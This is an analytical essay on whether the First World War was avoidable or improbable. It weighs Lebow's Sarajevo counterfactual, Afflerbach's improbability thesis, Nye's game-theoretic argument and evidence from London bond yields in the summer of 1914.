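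The murder also shocked both emperors. Franz Joseph was outraged by the killing of a member of his family. Wilhelm considered the archduke a friend and had spent time with him only two weeks earlier. He wanted Austria-Hungary to show that nobody could attack legitimate rulers and go unpunished.

The assassination also removed the leading advocate of peace in Vienna. Lebow draws on Samuel Williamson, who imagines that the assassins had killed General Oskar Potiorek, the governor of Bosnia, instead of Franz Ferdinand. Potiorek belonged to the war party, so his death would have weakened it. The archduke would have opposed war, as Tisza did, and their agreement would have carried weight because they disliked each other and normally disagreed about everything. Berchtold, whom Lebow considers weak, would have followed them, and the emperor probably would have too. Austria-Hungary would still have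 consulted Germany, but about a diplomatic response.

Lebow suggests that the murder may also have changed the mind of Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, about risking war. It made Austria-Hungary's survival as a useful ally look doubtful when he was already worried about Russia.

It also helped him win over the Social Democrats, the German workers' party, without whose support Lebow believes he would never have gone to war. In February 1913 Moltke had advised Conrad not to attack Serbia, because he thought Germans would refuse to back a war if Austria-Hungary had provoked it and the enemy seemed ready to compromise. In 1914 many Germans saw their country first as a bystander to a Balkan quarrel and then as the victim of Russian aggression, and on 4 August the Social Democrats voted for war credits.

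Finally, the murder let Wilhelm and Bethmann Hollweg approach war in small steps. Lebow thinks neither man could have brought himself to choose a European war outright. In early July the Austrian envoy asked only that Germany support its ally if Russia threatened to intervene, and both men expected Russia to back down. By the time Russia mobilized, they could tell themselves that they were reacting to someone else's decision.

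These claims are not equally well supported. The murder removed the archduke, and its effect on opinion in Vienna is easy to document. Lebow is much more tentative about the chancellor's change of mind, writing that the murder "may well have been" its catalyst and citing an email from the historian Konrad Jarausch. *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives! Book Review*, a blogger's assessment of the 2014 book, which repeats the list, accepts most of it but finds the claims about the psychology of the German leaders speculative. Evidence found by John Röhl is a bigger problem for the claim about the chancellor. It shows that in November 1912, well before the murder, Bethmann Hollweg was already pressing for support of Austria-Hungary even at the risk of war with Russia.

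Lebow's point about the Social Democrats is also less specific to Sarajevo than he suggests. Sympathy for Austria-Hungary may have helped, but by his own account the party also hated and feared tsarist Russia. Any crisis in which Russia appeared to be the aggressor might have had the same result.

The last effect on the list matters most for the wider dispute because it lets Lebow answer Levy's objection that German leaders would have found another pretext in time. Lebow can reply that generals might have done so, but that the kaiser and the chancellor, who had to decide, shrank from responsibility and needed a crisis that hid from them what they were doing. Whether he is right depends on the two men's characters, and the record of the crisis gives some support to both his reading of them and the opposing one.

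### How easily it could have failed

Many people tried to stop the visit. Reports of strong discontent in Sarajevo reached Vienna. Franz Ferdinand looked into postponing the trip, apparently with the emperor's encouragement. But the army went ahead with its maneuvers in Bosnia, and he felt he had to attend as inspector general. A leader of the Bosnian parliament urged General Potiorek to call off the visit because the population was hostile. The evening before the murder, the archduke's chamberlain begged him to skip Sarajevo, but Potiorek's aide, Lieutenant Colonel Erik von Merizzi, persuaded him to go by arguing that canceling would be a rebuke to Potiorek.

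On the morning of 28 June, six specially trained security officers should have ridden in the lead car, but their chief left without them and took three local policemen instead. The archduke rode in an open car along the Appel Quay, a riverside street where several assassins were waiting. The historian Brendan Simms recounts in his Engelsberg Ideas essay *Europe's century of catastrophe need not have happened* (2026) that one of them, Trifko Grabež, was too distracted to use his bomb or his pistol. Another, Nedeljko Čabrinović, threw the bomb, but the archduke's driver saw it coming and accelerated, and it bounced off the car. Merizzi, in the car behind, was among the wounded.

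The archduke dismissed the attack as madness and went on to the city hall. After the ceremony there, members of his party urged him to leave Sarajevo at once, and Potiorek advised a different route that would skip the planned museum visit. But Franz Ferdinand insisted on first driving to the hospital to see Merizzi, who had talked him into coming.

The cars drove back along the quay, this time at high speed. The lead car turned by mistake into Franz Joseph Street, and the next car followed. The archduke's driver was turning too when Potiorek ordered him to stop and back up. Princip was standing at the corner. As he drew his pistol, a policeman reached for his hand, but an accomplice struck the policeman, and Princip fired twice at point-blank range.

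Lebow concludes that it would have taken very little to save the archduke. Franz Ferdinand could have canceled the trip or left after the ceremony. Lebow says Princip's backers in Belgrade had sent an order to abort, which Princip could have obeyed. The cars could also have sped past him along the quay. Lebow observes that most royal processions keep to their routes and that most bodyguards would have rushed the couple to safety after the bomb. *The Uncertainties of Contingency*, a review of the 2014 book, quotes his remark that "the so-called factual, not the counterfactual" seems incredible here.

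The comparison with other royal processions is slightly misleading. The wrong turn was part of the original route, so a procession that kept to its published program would also have turned in front of Princip, though it would not have stopped there. A message telling the driver about the change of route would have saved the archduke. That small change is at least as easy to imagine, so Lebow's point stands.

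However, Europe's situation would have depended on how the archduke survived. If he had stayed away from Sarajevo, there would have been no July Crisis. If he had survived the bomb and gone home, Austria-Hungary would still have faced an attempt on its heir's life, made with weapons from a Serbian arsenal, and Conrad would probably have wanted war over that as well. In that case, Lebow's argument depends on the archduke's own opposition to war prevailing.

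Lebow even thinks that a failed attempt might have done some good by giving Nikola Pašić, the Serbian prime minister, a chance to bring the head of military intelligence under control. This man, known as Apis, was at odds with Pašić and had supplied the assassins. Lebow's evidence is that Pašić did bring him under control in the summer of 1915, and that a Serbian court later had him executed. But by then Serbia was fighting for its existence, and it is hard to know whether Pašić would have dared to move against Apis in peacetime.

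### Why the danger would have passed by 1917

Lebow argues that neither Britain, France, Italy, Serbia nor Russia would have started a war if Franz Ferdinand had lived. Britain was preoccupied with Ireland. France wanted Alsace-Lorraine back but felt itself growing weaker than Germany, and it could count on British help only if Germany attacked first. Italy's alliance held it back, and Serbia was occupied with its new subjects in Macedonia. Russia wanted influence in the Balkans without a war. Lebow quotes a German foreign minister, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, who remarked in 1910 that if Germany didn't conjure up a war, nobody else would. Lebow sees Paris and St Petersburg as more peaceful than Trachtenberg does, so his case for lasting peace depends largely on what would have happened in Berlin and Vienna.

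In Lebow's view, military weakness would have made Germany cautious. The general staff calculated that by 1917 Germany would have no hope of beating France and Russia one after the other. A direct attack on France across the Meuse and Moselle would have run into hills and fortresses, and Alfred von Schlieffen, Moltke's predecessor, had considered this in 1894 and quickly dropped it. An offensive in Poland was feasible, but the Russians could simply have retreated. Since there was no money for a larger army, the only sensible strategy left was to defend on both fronts. An army with a defensive plan gains nothing by striking first, so the generals would have lost their reason for a preventive war and, Lebow thinks, might even have become a force for peace.

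That last step is doubtful. Lebow mentions that some members of the general staff doubted in 1914 that their plan would work, but clung to it because they were committed to the offensive. Doubts might not have changed their minds in 1917 either.

For Austria-Hungary, Lebow relies on a change of emperor. Franz Joseph died in 1916, and his nephew Franz Ferdinand would have succeeded him. The archduke hated the settlement of 1867 that gave Hungary equal status within the empire, and his papers indicate that he would probably have begun his reign by bringing universal suffrage to Hungary, to strengthen its minorities against the Magyars. Budapest would have resisted, perhaps to the point of civil war, and Vienna would have been in no condition to attack Serbia. According to the historian Gavriel Rosenfeld's review in The Forward, *What If World War I Had Never Happened?*, Lebow's 2014 book instead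 stresses that the new emperor would have kept the peace because he had long been committed to good relations with Russia.

These two accounts are compatible, but they affect the risk of war differently. An emperor who wanted peace would have made war less likely, while an empire close to civil war might have tempted Romania, Serbia or Russia to intervene. Lebow considers only whether Vienna would have started a war.

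Some historians believe that Russia was close to revolution in 1914 and that the war delayed it by three years. If so, without the war Russia might have spent the next few years in turmoil, unable to pursue an aggressive policy in the Balkans.

This is hard to reconcile with what Lebow says about Germany. He expects German generals to become cautious because Russia completes its railways and its army program, but a Russia in the middle of a revolution would probably have completed neither. His argument does not require both the buildup and the revolution, since a strong Russia might have deterred Germany and a weak one would have stopped frightening it. But if Russia had been weak, the old German plan would still have been workable, and some generals would surely have seen a good opportunity to use it.

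Lebow writes in the chapter only that several more years of peace could have made war less likely. In *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction* (2009), an article previewing *Forbidden Fruit*, he says that without a war in 1914 Europe had "at least an even chance" of developing peacefully over the next decade. On his lowest estimate, then, the archduke's survival would have averted war in 1914 but left a great-power war before 1924 as likely as not. This is more modest than the chapter title "World War I unnecessary" might suggest. An even chance of ten years' peace corresponds to an average risk of war of about 7 percent a year. If nearly all the danger fell in the first three years, as he believes, the risk in each of those years could have been as high as one in five.

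In the 2014 book, quoted in *The Uncertainties of Contingency*, Lebow restates the condition for a war before 1917 as "another acute crisis and equally irresponsible behaviour by the great powers". Another acute crisis would not have been unusual, given how many there had been since 1905. Evans (2014), reviewing *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives!*, thinks the conflict between Austria-Hungary and Serbia would have continued and quite possibly deepened. Lebow's case therefore rests mainly on the second condition, irresponsible behaviour, and on his belief that only something like the murder would have made the powers behave as they did.

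### A better world and a worse one

Most of the 2014 book describes what might have happened if the archduke had survived. Lebow offers a best and a worst plausible world, and which one results depends on Germany's political development.

In the better world, as The Washington Times (2014) summarizes it, Franz Ferdinand becomes emperor in 1916 and his reforms ease the empire's tensions. The German parliament forces the kaiser to accept cuts in military spending negotiated with Britain and France, and Germany gradually becomes a constitutional democracy. The Russian Empire breaks up, but the Bolsheviks fail. Leading physicists, including Einstein, pledge not to work on an atomic bomb, and nobody builds one.

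In the worse world, the German army seizes power in the 1920s. A long cold war follows between a German-led bloc and the western democracies, with the United States standing apart. Then the British mistake a training tape in their radar system for a German attack, and ten million people die in the first moments of a nuclear war.

The better world has drawbacks too. Europe's empires last longer, and the civil rights movement makes less progress in America. Antibiotics reach the market later, according to a list in NPR's *A World Without World War I, Featuring Health-Nut Hitler*, compiled from a conversation with Lebow, MacMillan and Clark.

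Lebow makes his argument about 1914 in the chapter "Preventing World War I". The two worlds are illustrations, and the chapters of invented biographies are partly a joke. In them, Lenin teaches Russian history at Columbia and gives low grades, Richard Nixon preaches the prosperity gospel, and Hitler sells health products by mail. The Washington Times's reviewer objects that Barack Obama, whom Lebow makes governor of Hawaii, would almost certainly never have been born, since his father would have had little reason to leave colonial Kenya for Honolulu. This is a fair criticism of the biographies, but it has no bearing on whether Austria-Hungary would have attacked Serbia in 1914.

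Lebow is fairly clear about this distinction. His chapter for Goertz and Levy includes two shorter sketches of the same kind, and he explains there that it would be inconsistent to argue that the war was contingent and then insist that some particular alternative had to follow. The details also vary between versions. In the earlier dark scenario, the twentieth century ends with a nuclear standoff and a gloomy best-seller about the inevitability of war, but no bombs have fallen.

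The worlds do add the point that averting the war need not have made the century better. Someone who finds the nuclear ending plausible could agree with everything Lebow says about Sarajevo and still doubt that Europe would have been better off if the driver had gone straight on.

### What structural theories leave out

More broadly, Lebow criticizes theories that explain war solely by structural factors such as the balance of power, the alliance system or the number of great powers. He thinks these theories identify conditions under which war is possible but assume that a catalyst will occur. He doesn't claim that 1914 refutes them.

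If enough uranium is packed together, a chain reaction will follow, because there are trillions of atoms and some of them are always decaying. International politics has only a handful of actors, and their rivalry doesn't guarantee that one of them will set off a war. A catalyst may come too late or be of the wrong kind, and the underlying conditions may change in the meantime.

If he is right, statistical studies of war also have a problem. Researchers usually compare cases that ended in war with cases that didn't, looking for conditions that were more common in the first group. But some of the peaceful cases may have had every condition for war except a catalyst, and a researcher would count them as evidence against a theory that was correct about the danger. Thompson replies that researchers can find out whether wars break out more often under certain conditions without knowing anything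 about the catalysts. He seems right, although a theory confirmed this way would give only a probability of war in 1914.

Lebow also doubts that theories that assume rational leaders can explain the decision to go to war. Austria-Hungary had no suitable plan for fighting Serbia and Russia at once, and its leaders knew that a long war would make them dependent on Germany. Yet they chose the policy most likely to bring Russia in. *What can international relations theory learn from the origins of World War I?* (2014) extends the criticism to deterrence theory and to power transition theory, which explains major wars by the rise of a challenger to the leading state. Lebow emphasizes there that leaders exaggerate both the constraints on themselves and the freedom of others.

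To show that 1914 wasn't a freak event, Lebow also examines the Second World War and the end of the Cold War, the other two events that he thinks transformed the international system in the twentieth century. In both he finds the same mixture of independent causes, chance timing and leaders who badly misjudged the results of their actions. He admits that three cases are too few for a statistical argument, but points out that the century provides no others.

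Lebow concludes that nobody can predict events of this sort. He recommends that analysts write several scenarios, decide in advance what evidence would favor each one, and revise them as events unfold. In his 2014 book, he warns against simply extending current trends, citing planners in nineteenth-century New York who feared that by 1950 horse manure would lie six feet deep in parts of Manhattan.

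Lebow's own forecast for 1917 is open to the same doubts. He infers from the military balance that German generals would have turned cautious, which is structural reasoning of the kind he criticizes. He has a partial defense if structural causes are necessary for war but not sufficient. Their presence in June 1914 then didn't guarantee a war, but their disappearance by 1917 would have prevented one. That defense works only if the conditions he expects to disappear were necessary. Germany's hope of a quick victory may have been necessary for a war that Germany started, but not obviously for one that began with a rearmed Russia refusing to give way in the Balkans.

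## The case that a great war was improbable in 1914

The improbability thesis holds that a general European war was possible but unlikely before July 1914. This goes further than Lebow, who grants that Europe was prone to war. The puzzle is then how a fairly stable continent went to war in little more than five weeks.

*An Improbable War?* (Afflerbach and Stevenson, 2007) particularly challenges the notion that the war was inevitable. The volume grew out of a 2004 symposium at Emory University, and its eighteen contributors considered whether the war followed logically from the political conditions of 1914 or broke with them. The answer affects how much individuals mattered. If the war grew out of the outlook of a whole generation, it hardly mattered who held office in Vienna or Berlin, but if it went against that outlook, it resulted from terrible professional mistakes by a fairly small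 group of diplomats, politicians and generals.

In *An Improbable War*, the editors argue that the war departed abruptly from the trends of European political culture. A review of the volume ends with a line from a French school book of the time that summarizes their position: "war is not probable, but it is possible."

### How far the contributors agree

The contributors agree less than the title suggests. In *»Grosser Krieg«, grosse Ursachen?*, a German essay on recent research, Weinrich (2013) finds that only two chapters, Afflerbach's own and one by Friedrich Kießling, defend the thesis in its strict sense. Schroeder and Röhl reject it, for the reasons they give elsewhere. Ute Frevert leans toward their view, arguing that ideas of manly honor shared across Europe made mediation much harder at the height of the July Crisis.

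Most of the others fall somewhere in between. Matthias Schulz thinks the old practice of congresses and conferences could still have settled the quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, but also that the international system was losing its ethical foundations, which made war more likely. He counts crises and finds that Austria-Hungary caused more instability than any other power, whereas Schroeder sees it largely as a victim. Samuel Williamson considers war highly unlikely, but only until the murder of Franz Ferdinand. Günther Kronenbitter shows that Moltke and Conrad expected a continental war to be ruinous but still prepared for one out of a narrow sense of duty. He concludes that their planning endangered peace but did not make war unavoidable.

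Jost Dülffer finds that arms control had little chance while every state insisted on deciding the size of its own forces. But diplomats envisaged a third Hague peace conference for 1915, and the movement for arbitration might have gained strength. Joshua Sanborn finds that patriotic societies were spreading in Russia and schooling was becoming more military, but that pacifists and conservatives, including the tsar, resisted these changes. In his account, concern for Russia's standing as a great power pushed its leaders into a war that nobody there greeted with enthusiasm.

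The last chapters describe the view from outside Europe. According to Mustafa Aksakal, Ottoman leaders thought a local war probable and even hoped for one, but probably did not foresee a general one. Fraser Harbutt reports that the outbreak shocked Americans, and Frederick Dickinson finds similar surprise in Japan. Weinrich doubts that this proves much, since newspaper readers in New York or Tokyo could not have known what European cabinets expected.

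Many of these chapters show that the war was avoidable, which is a weaker claim than that it was improbable, since even an event with a 70 percent chance of happening is avoidable. A historian who shows that a conference could have settled the crisis has refuted the claim that war was inevitable in the summer of 1914, but has not shown how likely the powers were to hold one. The case that war was improbable therefore depends mostly on the two chapters that try to show it was.

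### What people expected after Sarajevo

Afflerbach begins with the fact that many people who had lived through the years before 1914 remembered them as a golden age of security, which is hard to reconcile with the picture of a continent going from one crisis to the next. These memories are weak evidence, since almost any peace would look golden after four years of war, so he asks what people expected at the time.

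Afflerbach's central argument is that if Europeans had believed a great war to be unavoidable, they would have expected the murders at Sarajevo to lead to one quickly. They didn't, and the outbreak a month later took the governing elites completely by surprise. Afflerbach infers that they had never thought a great war probable. They knew how destructive it would be and how heavily every power had armed, and they assumed nobody would risk it.

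As Weinrich recounts, Afflerbach supports this with the negotiations to renew the Triple Alliance in December 1912. They came after the Second Moroccan Crisis and during the First Balkan War, when the allies had good reason to think about fighting. Yet Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy gave little attention to a European war and considered it very unlikely. Some even took the peaceful end of the Moroccan crisis as a sign that the great powers had come to strongly dislike military adventures.

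But Wilhelm also held his war council in December 1912, and there Moltke called for war "the sooner the better". The two pieces of evidence are compatible, because diplomats negotiating a treaty and generals meeting their emperor had different concerns, and the council put off any general war. But what historians think "Germany" expected depends heavily on whose papers they read.

Afflerbach replies that even the generals who dreamed of a great war thought it improbable. He reads the retired general Friedrich von Bernhardi's notorious *Germany and the Next War* (1912) more as an attempt to sound confident than as a forecast.

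Europe's socialists are a harder case, because they had been warning of a great war for years. Afflerbach calls them the only faction that did not seem to share the common belief that such a war was improbable. August Bebel, who led the German party until his death in 1913, predicted a great smash-up that would bring down the existing order. Afflerbach argues that the socialists did not believe their own warnings, but would not give up one of their most effective arguments against the government. As evidence, he points out that the war surprised them as much as everyone else. On 30 July, the day before a nationalist shot him dead, the French socialist leader Jean Jaurès still thought that everything would be settled, as it had been after Agadir.

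Jaurès's remark is good evidence because he made it when he had most reason to be afraid. Afflerbach is less convincing on Bernhardi and the socialists. If he discounts Bernhardi's prediction of war as an attempt to keep up his own courage, and the socialists' predictions as campaigning, it is difficult to think of anything written before 1914 that would count against his thesis. He has a principled reason for discounting them, since people's surprise in July is a check on what they had said earlier. But his argument then depends almost entirely on that surprise.

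The test also conflates expecting a great war eventually with expecting the next crisis to cause one. People who live on an earthquake fault may be certain that a big earthquake is due and still be astonished when it happens. The calm after Sarajevo shows that few people thought a great war was imminent, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they expected one within ten years. Mombauer's finding that every government feared a major war at some point suggests that many of their leaders did.

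### Détente, armaments and the public mood

Kießling's chapter gives a reason for contemporaries to have been confident, which Afflerbach's test leaves out. Kießling studies détente, the attempts of powers in opposite alliances to improve relations, whereas most accounts of the prewar years focus on what raised tension. He finds that these attempts were frequent and often worked, and describes the alliances as an "unstable system of blocs" that the powers had to keep putting back together. The best example is the easing of relations between Britain and Germany from 1911 to 1913, which reduced the risk of war and let the powers mediate together during the Balkan Wars. Kießling sees the crises before 1914 as a series of wars that governments had avoided.

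However, he doesn't think détente was simply good for peace, because it made governments more nervous as well as making the system more flexible. A government that saw its ally becoming friendly with the other side had to wonder whether the ally would still support it in an emergency. By the summer of 1914, governments were giving a very high priority to holding their alliances together. This is close to Kronenbitter's point that uncertainty about allies did more harm than rigid commitments.

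Michael Epkenhans and David Stevenson take up the arms races, which Grey had blamed for making war inevitable. Epkenhans deals with the navies. Tirpitz overcame all opposition to his fleet within the German government, and the rivalry that followed poisoned relations with Britain. But by 1914 the worst of the rivalry was over. Britain had won, partly because the German navy had run out of money. Nye (2014) notes in *Inevitability and War* that in June 1914 Britain sent four dreadnoughts, its newest type of battleship, on a state visit to the German port of Kiel. British and German sailors were strolling along the quay together on 28 June when they heard that the archduke had been assassinated. Britain would not have left four of its best ships in an enemy harbor if its government had expected war.

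Even if the naval race did nothing to start the war, it could still have affected the war's scale. The race gave Britain a reason to draw closer to France, and Britain's entry made the war much larger. Epkenhans answers the claim that the race drove the powers into war in 1914, but does not rule out this effect on the war's scale.

The land race was more dangerous, because it was still speeding up and because it gave German generals their deadline of 1917. Stevenson agrees that it destabilized relations between the powers and calls it a critical danger to peace. But earlier arms races had ended without fighting, and he thinks this one might have turned into something like a cold war, with two armed camps and no attack. He takes a middle position in the volume, treating peace in 1914 as a real possibility but far from certain.

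Research since the 1970s has discredited the long-held view that cheering crowds greeted the war all over Europe, which had made it easy to believe that European society wanted it. Weinrich sees the improbability thesis partly as an attempt to work out what this research implies about the war's causes. Roger Chickering surveys the research and adds a study of Freiburg, a middle-sized city in southwestern Germany. He concludes that the dramatic scenes of the summer of 1914 had local political causes and are not evidence of a deep-seated German enthusiasm that made war probable.

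*Dance of the Furies* (2011) by Michael Neiberg, which Weinrich discusses in the same essay, uses letters, diaries and newspapers to reach a similar conclusion for the whole continent. Neiberg finds that ordinary Europeans neither expected nor wanted the war, and that the crises since 1905 had, if anything, persuaded them that the alliances kept the peace. Once the war began, they accepted it because they thought their own country was defending itself.

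This refutes the argument that popular passion made the war inevitable. It does little to answer Copeland or Röhl, who blame a few men in Berlin. Neiberg sets those men aside and guesses that perhaps a dozen people across Europe either wanted the war or blundered into it. If he is right, the peaceful mood of several hundred million other people could not have made war very improbable.

### Confidence in peace and belief in war

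Afflerbach and Kießling both use European leaders' confidence in peace to explain how the war began. Governments had settled one crisis after another, and some statesmen became so sure a great war would not happen that they stopped taking precautions against it. The review of the volume compares these statesmen to the crew of the Titanic, who did not slow down among the icebergs.

Kurt Riezler, a close adviser of Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg, argued in a book on world politics published in the spring of 1914 that the great powers had become very reluctant to fight each other. He concluded that a government could pursue a policy of "calculated risk", pressing its opponents hard in the expectation that they would give way. A few months later the chancellor seems to have reasoned much the same way. According to Riezler's diary, which Weinrich quotes, Bethmann Hollweg hoped for a quick fait accompli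 against Serbia, followed by friendliness toward the Entente, so that Europe could absorb the shock. Nye writes that German leaders expected a repeat of the Bosnian crisis, in which Russia had backed down, and that they went ahead with their summer holidays to avoid alarming anyone.

This explains a good deal about July 1914, but it creates a problem for the thesis. Afflerbach infers from the leaders' confidence that war was improbable. He also argues that their confidence made them reckless, and recklessness makes war more probable. The more careless the leaders were, the less we can learn about the real danger from their estimate of it. If the Titanic's officers thought a collision very unlikely, that would help explain why they kept up their speed, but it would be a poor reason to conclude that a collision really was unlikely that night.

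Afflerbach might reply that the danger arose only in July, when Austria-Hungary and Germany took a risk they had declined before. But Riezler's book shows that the overconfidence already existed in the spring and could have affected whichever crisis came next. If so, every crisis after about 1912 was more dangerous than the people managing it believed.

Earlier historians argued that German leaders were not at all confident of peace. In an influential 1986 essay, the historian Wolfgang Mommsen described a "topos", or commonplace, of inevitable war in German foreign policy and public opinion during the last decade of peace. He dated the start of what he called a cult of inevitability to the Second Moroccan Crisis of 1911. Afflerbach adapted the title of his chapter, "The Topos of Improbable War", from Mommsen's. Many historians have since attributed Germany's conduct in July 1914 to this kind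 of fatalism, which made a preventive war attractive.

So a government could take the same gamble of backing Austria-Hungary for opposite reasons, either because it was confident that Russia would give way or because it was fatalistic and thought war with Russia would come anyway. One government, or even one person, could hold both beliefs. A German minister could have thought that war was bound to come by 1917 but that Russia, which had not finished rearming, would probably back down in 1914. The gamble would then have looked attractive whichever way it turned out. This can also reconcile Mommsen's evidence with Afflerbach's, since Mommsen's Germans were mostly talking about the next several years and Afflerbach's about the immediate crisis.

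Nye uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to explain why a belief in inevitable war is dangerous in itself. In a single round of this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Players who expect to meet many more times can learn to cooperate, because anyone who betrays the other now will suffer for it in later rounds. That restraint disappears when they think the last round is near. A government convinced that war is coming thinks it is close to the last round, so it has little to gain from cooperating and a lot to lose by striking second.

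Nye's example is from Greece in the fifth century BC, when Athens had a truce with Sparta and Corcyra, now Corfu, asked Athens for an alliance that would endanger the truce. Greece had three considerable navies, those of Athens, Corcyra and Corinth, which was on Sparta's side. The Corcyreans argued that if war came, Athens could either have two of the three fleets on its side or face two against it. The Athenians accepted because, according to the historian Thucydides, they generally believed that war was bound to come anyway. The alliance helped to bring on the war. Nye sees the same logic in July 1914, when governments debated whether they could risk delaying mobilization. He names Moltke and the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, as two men who believed that war with Russia was inevitable.

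The argument works only if people expect war fairly soon. Someone who expects war in thirty years still has many rounds left to play. In Berlin, the 1917 deadline meant that the last round was close, and Berchtold argued much the same in Vienna. Elsewhere, the same fear might have had milder effects, such as closer ties with an ally.

Nye also counts complacency about peace among the causes of the war. He points out that the great powers had not fought each other in Europe for forty years and that one crisis after another had proved manageable. He doesn't discuss how this complacency fits with fatalism, and he concludes that war was probable in 1914 but not inevitable. The two sides share much of their evidence, since Kießling relies mainly on the long peace and the settled crises to argue that war was improbable, while Nye uses them to help explain why it was likely.

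### Bond prices before August 1914

Politicians and generals had reasons to say things they didn't believe. Investors lost money if they were wrong, so the prices they paid are a useful check on what people expected. Government bond prices are especially useful because a great war would force governments to borrow heavily and might lead some to default. Investors who feared one should therefore have sold their bonds. Selling lowers a bond's price, which raises its yield (the annual interest as a percentage of the price), so a rising yield is a sign of fear.

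Ferguson (2008), in *Earning from History?*, collected weekly yields in London from *The Economist* for the summer of 1914. This table gives them in percent from the last Friday before the murder to the week when the exchanges closed:

| Date | Britain | France | Russia | Austria | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | 3.33 | 3.59 | 4.13 | 4.71 | 3.90 |
| 3 July | 3.31 | 3.58 | 4.13 | 4.65 | 3.90 |
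| 10 July | 3.30 | 3.62 | 4.13 | 4.65 | 3.92 |
| 17 July | 3.29 | 3.62 | 4.13 | 4.94 | 3.92 |
| 24 July | 3.33 | 3.69 | 4.13 | 5.00 | 3.95 |
| 31 July | 3.55 | 3.64 | 4.24 | 5.13 | 4.11 |

In the week after the assassination, the yield on Austrian bonds fell. It rose sharply between 10 and 17 July, before Vienna had sent its ultimatum, but yields on the other four powers' bonds hardly moved until the last week of the month. The first mention of possible financial trouble from the crisis that Ferguson could find in the English-language press was on page 19 of *The Times* for 22 July. Even Lord Rothschild thought the trouble in the Balkans would blow over, according to Standpoint's *Insider War Trading* (2014).

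The Vienna stock exchange closed on 27 July, the other exchanges in continental Europe had closed by 30 July, and London and New York closed the next day. Londoners queued at the Bank of England to change their banknotes for gold. The London exchange, which had never closed like this since its founding in 1773, stayed shut until January 1915.

The bond market had been calm for decades. Ferguson (2006), in *Political risk and the international bond market*, used prices and the financial press to study how political events affected investors from the middle of the nineteenth century to the war. Before about 1880, political news had often caused sharp swings in the great powers' bond prices, but the later crises over Morocco and the Balkans barely moved prices in London. Investors still thought a great war would do harm. Ferguson (2005), in *Political Risk and the International Bond Market*,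 writes that the editors of *The Economist* found it obvious that war would have drastic consequences for the markets.

Investors' fear of a great war could have grown after Sarajevo without a noticeable change in these prices. By the end of 1914 Austrian government bonds had lost 23 percent of their value and British ones 9.3 percent. If investors had foreseen exactly these losses in a great war, and had raised their estimate of its chance by ten percentage points after Sarajevo, Austrian bonds should have fallen by about 2.3 percent and their yield should have risen from 4.71 to about 4.82 percent. The yield had made the same move between 5 and 12 June, when little was happening. The yield on British bonds would have changed by about three hundredths of a percentage point, which nobody would have noticed.

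If investors expected a great war to cause much larger losses, the lack of movement in bond prices is more informative. A holder of British government bonds had lost 46 percent by 1920, after inflation. If investors had expected a loss of that size, a rise of ten percentage points in the chance of war should have lifted the British yield from 3.33 percent to about 3.49, a noticeable change. The prices therefore make it unlikely that investors were very frightened in early July, but they don't rule out a smaller rise in the chance investors gave to a great war, say from 5 percent to 10.

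Later work also finds that investors did price the danger of war. Verdickt's *Is bad news ever good for stocks?* compares an index of the threat of war, built from articles in *The Economist* between 1885 and 1913, with the returns on shares from seven countries listed in Brussels. Returns were about 3 percent lower in months when the threat rose, and about 9 percent lower in months when articles about the outbreak of actual wars increased. But prices usually recovered after a mere threat, which may be how investors learned to hold their shares through a crisis. The data stop in December 1913, so they can't show what investors thought the following summer.

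Hanedar, Göktan and İnce (2025) use bond prices from the years before 1914 to suggest that regional conflicts in Africa and the Balkans led investors to begin anticipating major wars, although they also stress how hard these were to foresee. Their finding is hard to reconcile with the view that the war came without warning. It may depend partly on which bonds one looks at, since people who held the debt of a state close to the fighting had more to worry about than holders of British bonds. Prices also don't distinguish very well between fear of another Balkan war and fear of a war among all the great powers.

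### Whether surprise shows that a war was unlikely

Ferguson concludes from the London prices that the war cannot have been highly probable beforehand, because "otherwise more contemporaries would have seen it coming". Afflerbach's test follows the same reasoning. But an event can surprise everyone and still have been likely, if everyone misjudged the danger.

Ferguson makes this objection himself at the end of the same article. Writing in 2008, he warns that calm markets show only that the world has avoided a major war in the recent past, not that it will avoid one in the future. It is hard to see why this should hold for 2008 and not for 1914. He also borrows the economist John Maynard Keynes's idea that the prospect of a European war is uncertain, in the sense that nobody can calculate a probability for it. If that was true in 1914, a low bond yield meant only that investors had left war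 out of their calculations, not that they thought it improbable.

In a published comment on the article, the economist Barry Eichengreen lists three possible reasons for markets to stay calm in a dangerous world. The danger may be small. Investors may suffer from "disaster myopia", a tendency to discount a catastrophe more heavily as more time passes since the last one. Or they may see the danger correctly while cheap credit and strong growth hold prices up. He was discussing terrorism after 2001, but all three could apply to 1914. By then the great powers of Europe had been at peace with one another for over forty years, and money had been plentiful.

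In the 1930s investors did see a war coming. German bonds in London began to fall almost as soon as Hitler took office in 1933, and by the autumn of 1938 *The Economist* thought that few people in the City could have missed the strong possibility of war. This suggests that markets can register a large danger, though these investors had already lived through 1914. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, however, markets showed only mild and brief anxiety. Ferguson thinks investors had realized that hedging against a nuclear war was futile. Few people would now take the markets' calm as evidence that the crisis posed little danger.

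The contemporaries' record of successful predictions is also weak evidence that a great war was improbable. They had expected peace in the crises of 1905, 1908, 1911 and 1912–13, and each time they had been right. If each crisis had carried a 2 percent risk of a great war, the chance of getting through all four would have been about 92 percent. With a 20 percent risk each time, it would have been about 41 percent. Four peaceful outcomes therefore favor the lower figure by only a little more than two to one. A statesman who had seen all four crises end well could easily have believed the system was safe even if it was dangerous.

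On 7 July Austria-Hungary's ministers decided to provoke a war with Serbia, and they hid that decision from the other powers for more than two weeks. The blank check was secret too. A London investor who stayed calm on 17 July was reasoning sensibly from the newspapers, while men in Vienna were drafting an ultimatum designed to be rejected. Perhaps some of their plans had leaked, which would explain the jump in Austrian yields that week. Even so, people were surprised in July partly because two governments had hidden their plans well.

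The improbability thesis still has some support, because it concerns the period before July. If Europe had been visibly sliding toward war for ten years, governments and at least some well-informed people with money at stake should have acted accordingly. Most didn't, as the ships at Kiel show. This is real evidence against the idea that everyone could see the war coming. It is weaker evidence about the actual odds, because the intentions of a few leaders mattered most and were hard to observe even before the murder. Moltke and Conrad, for example, kept what they agreed in May private.

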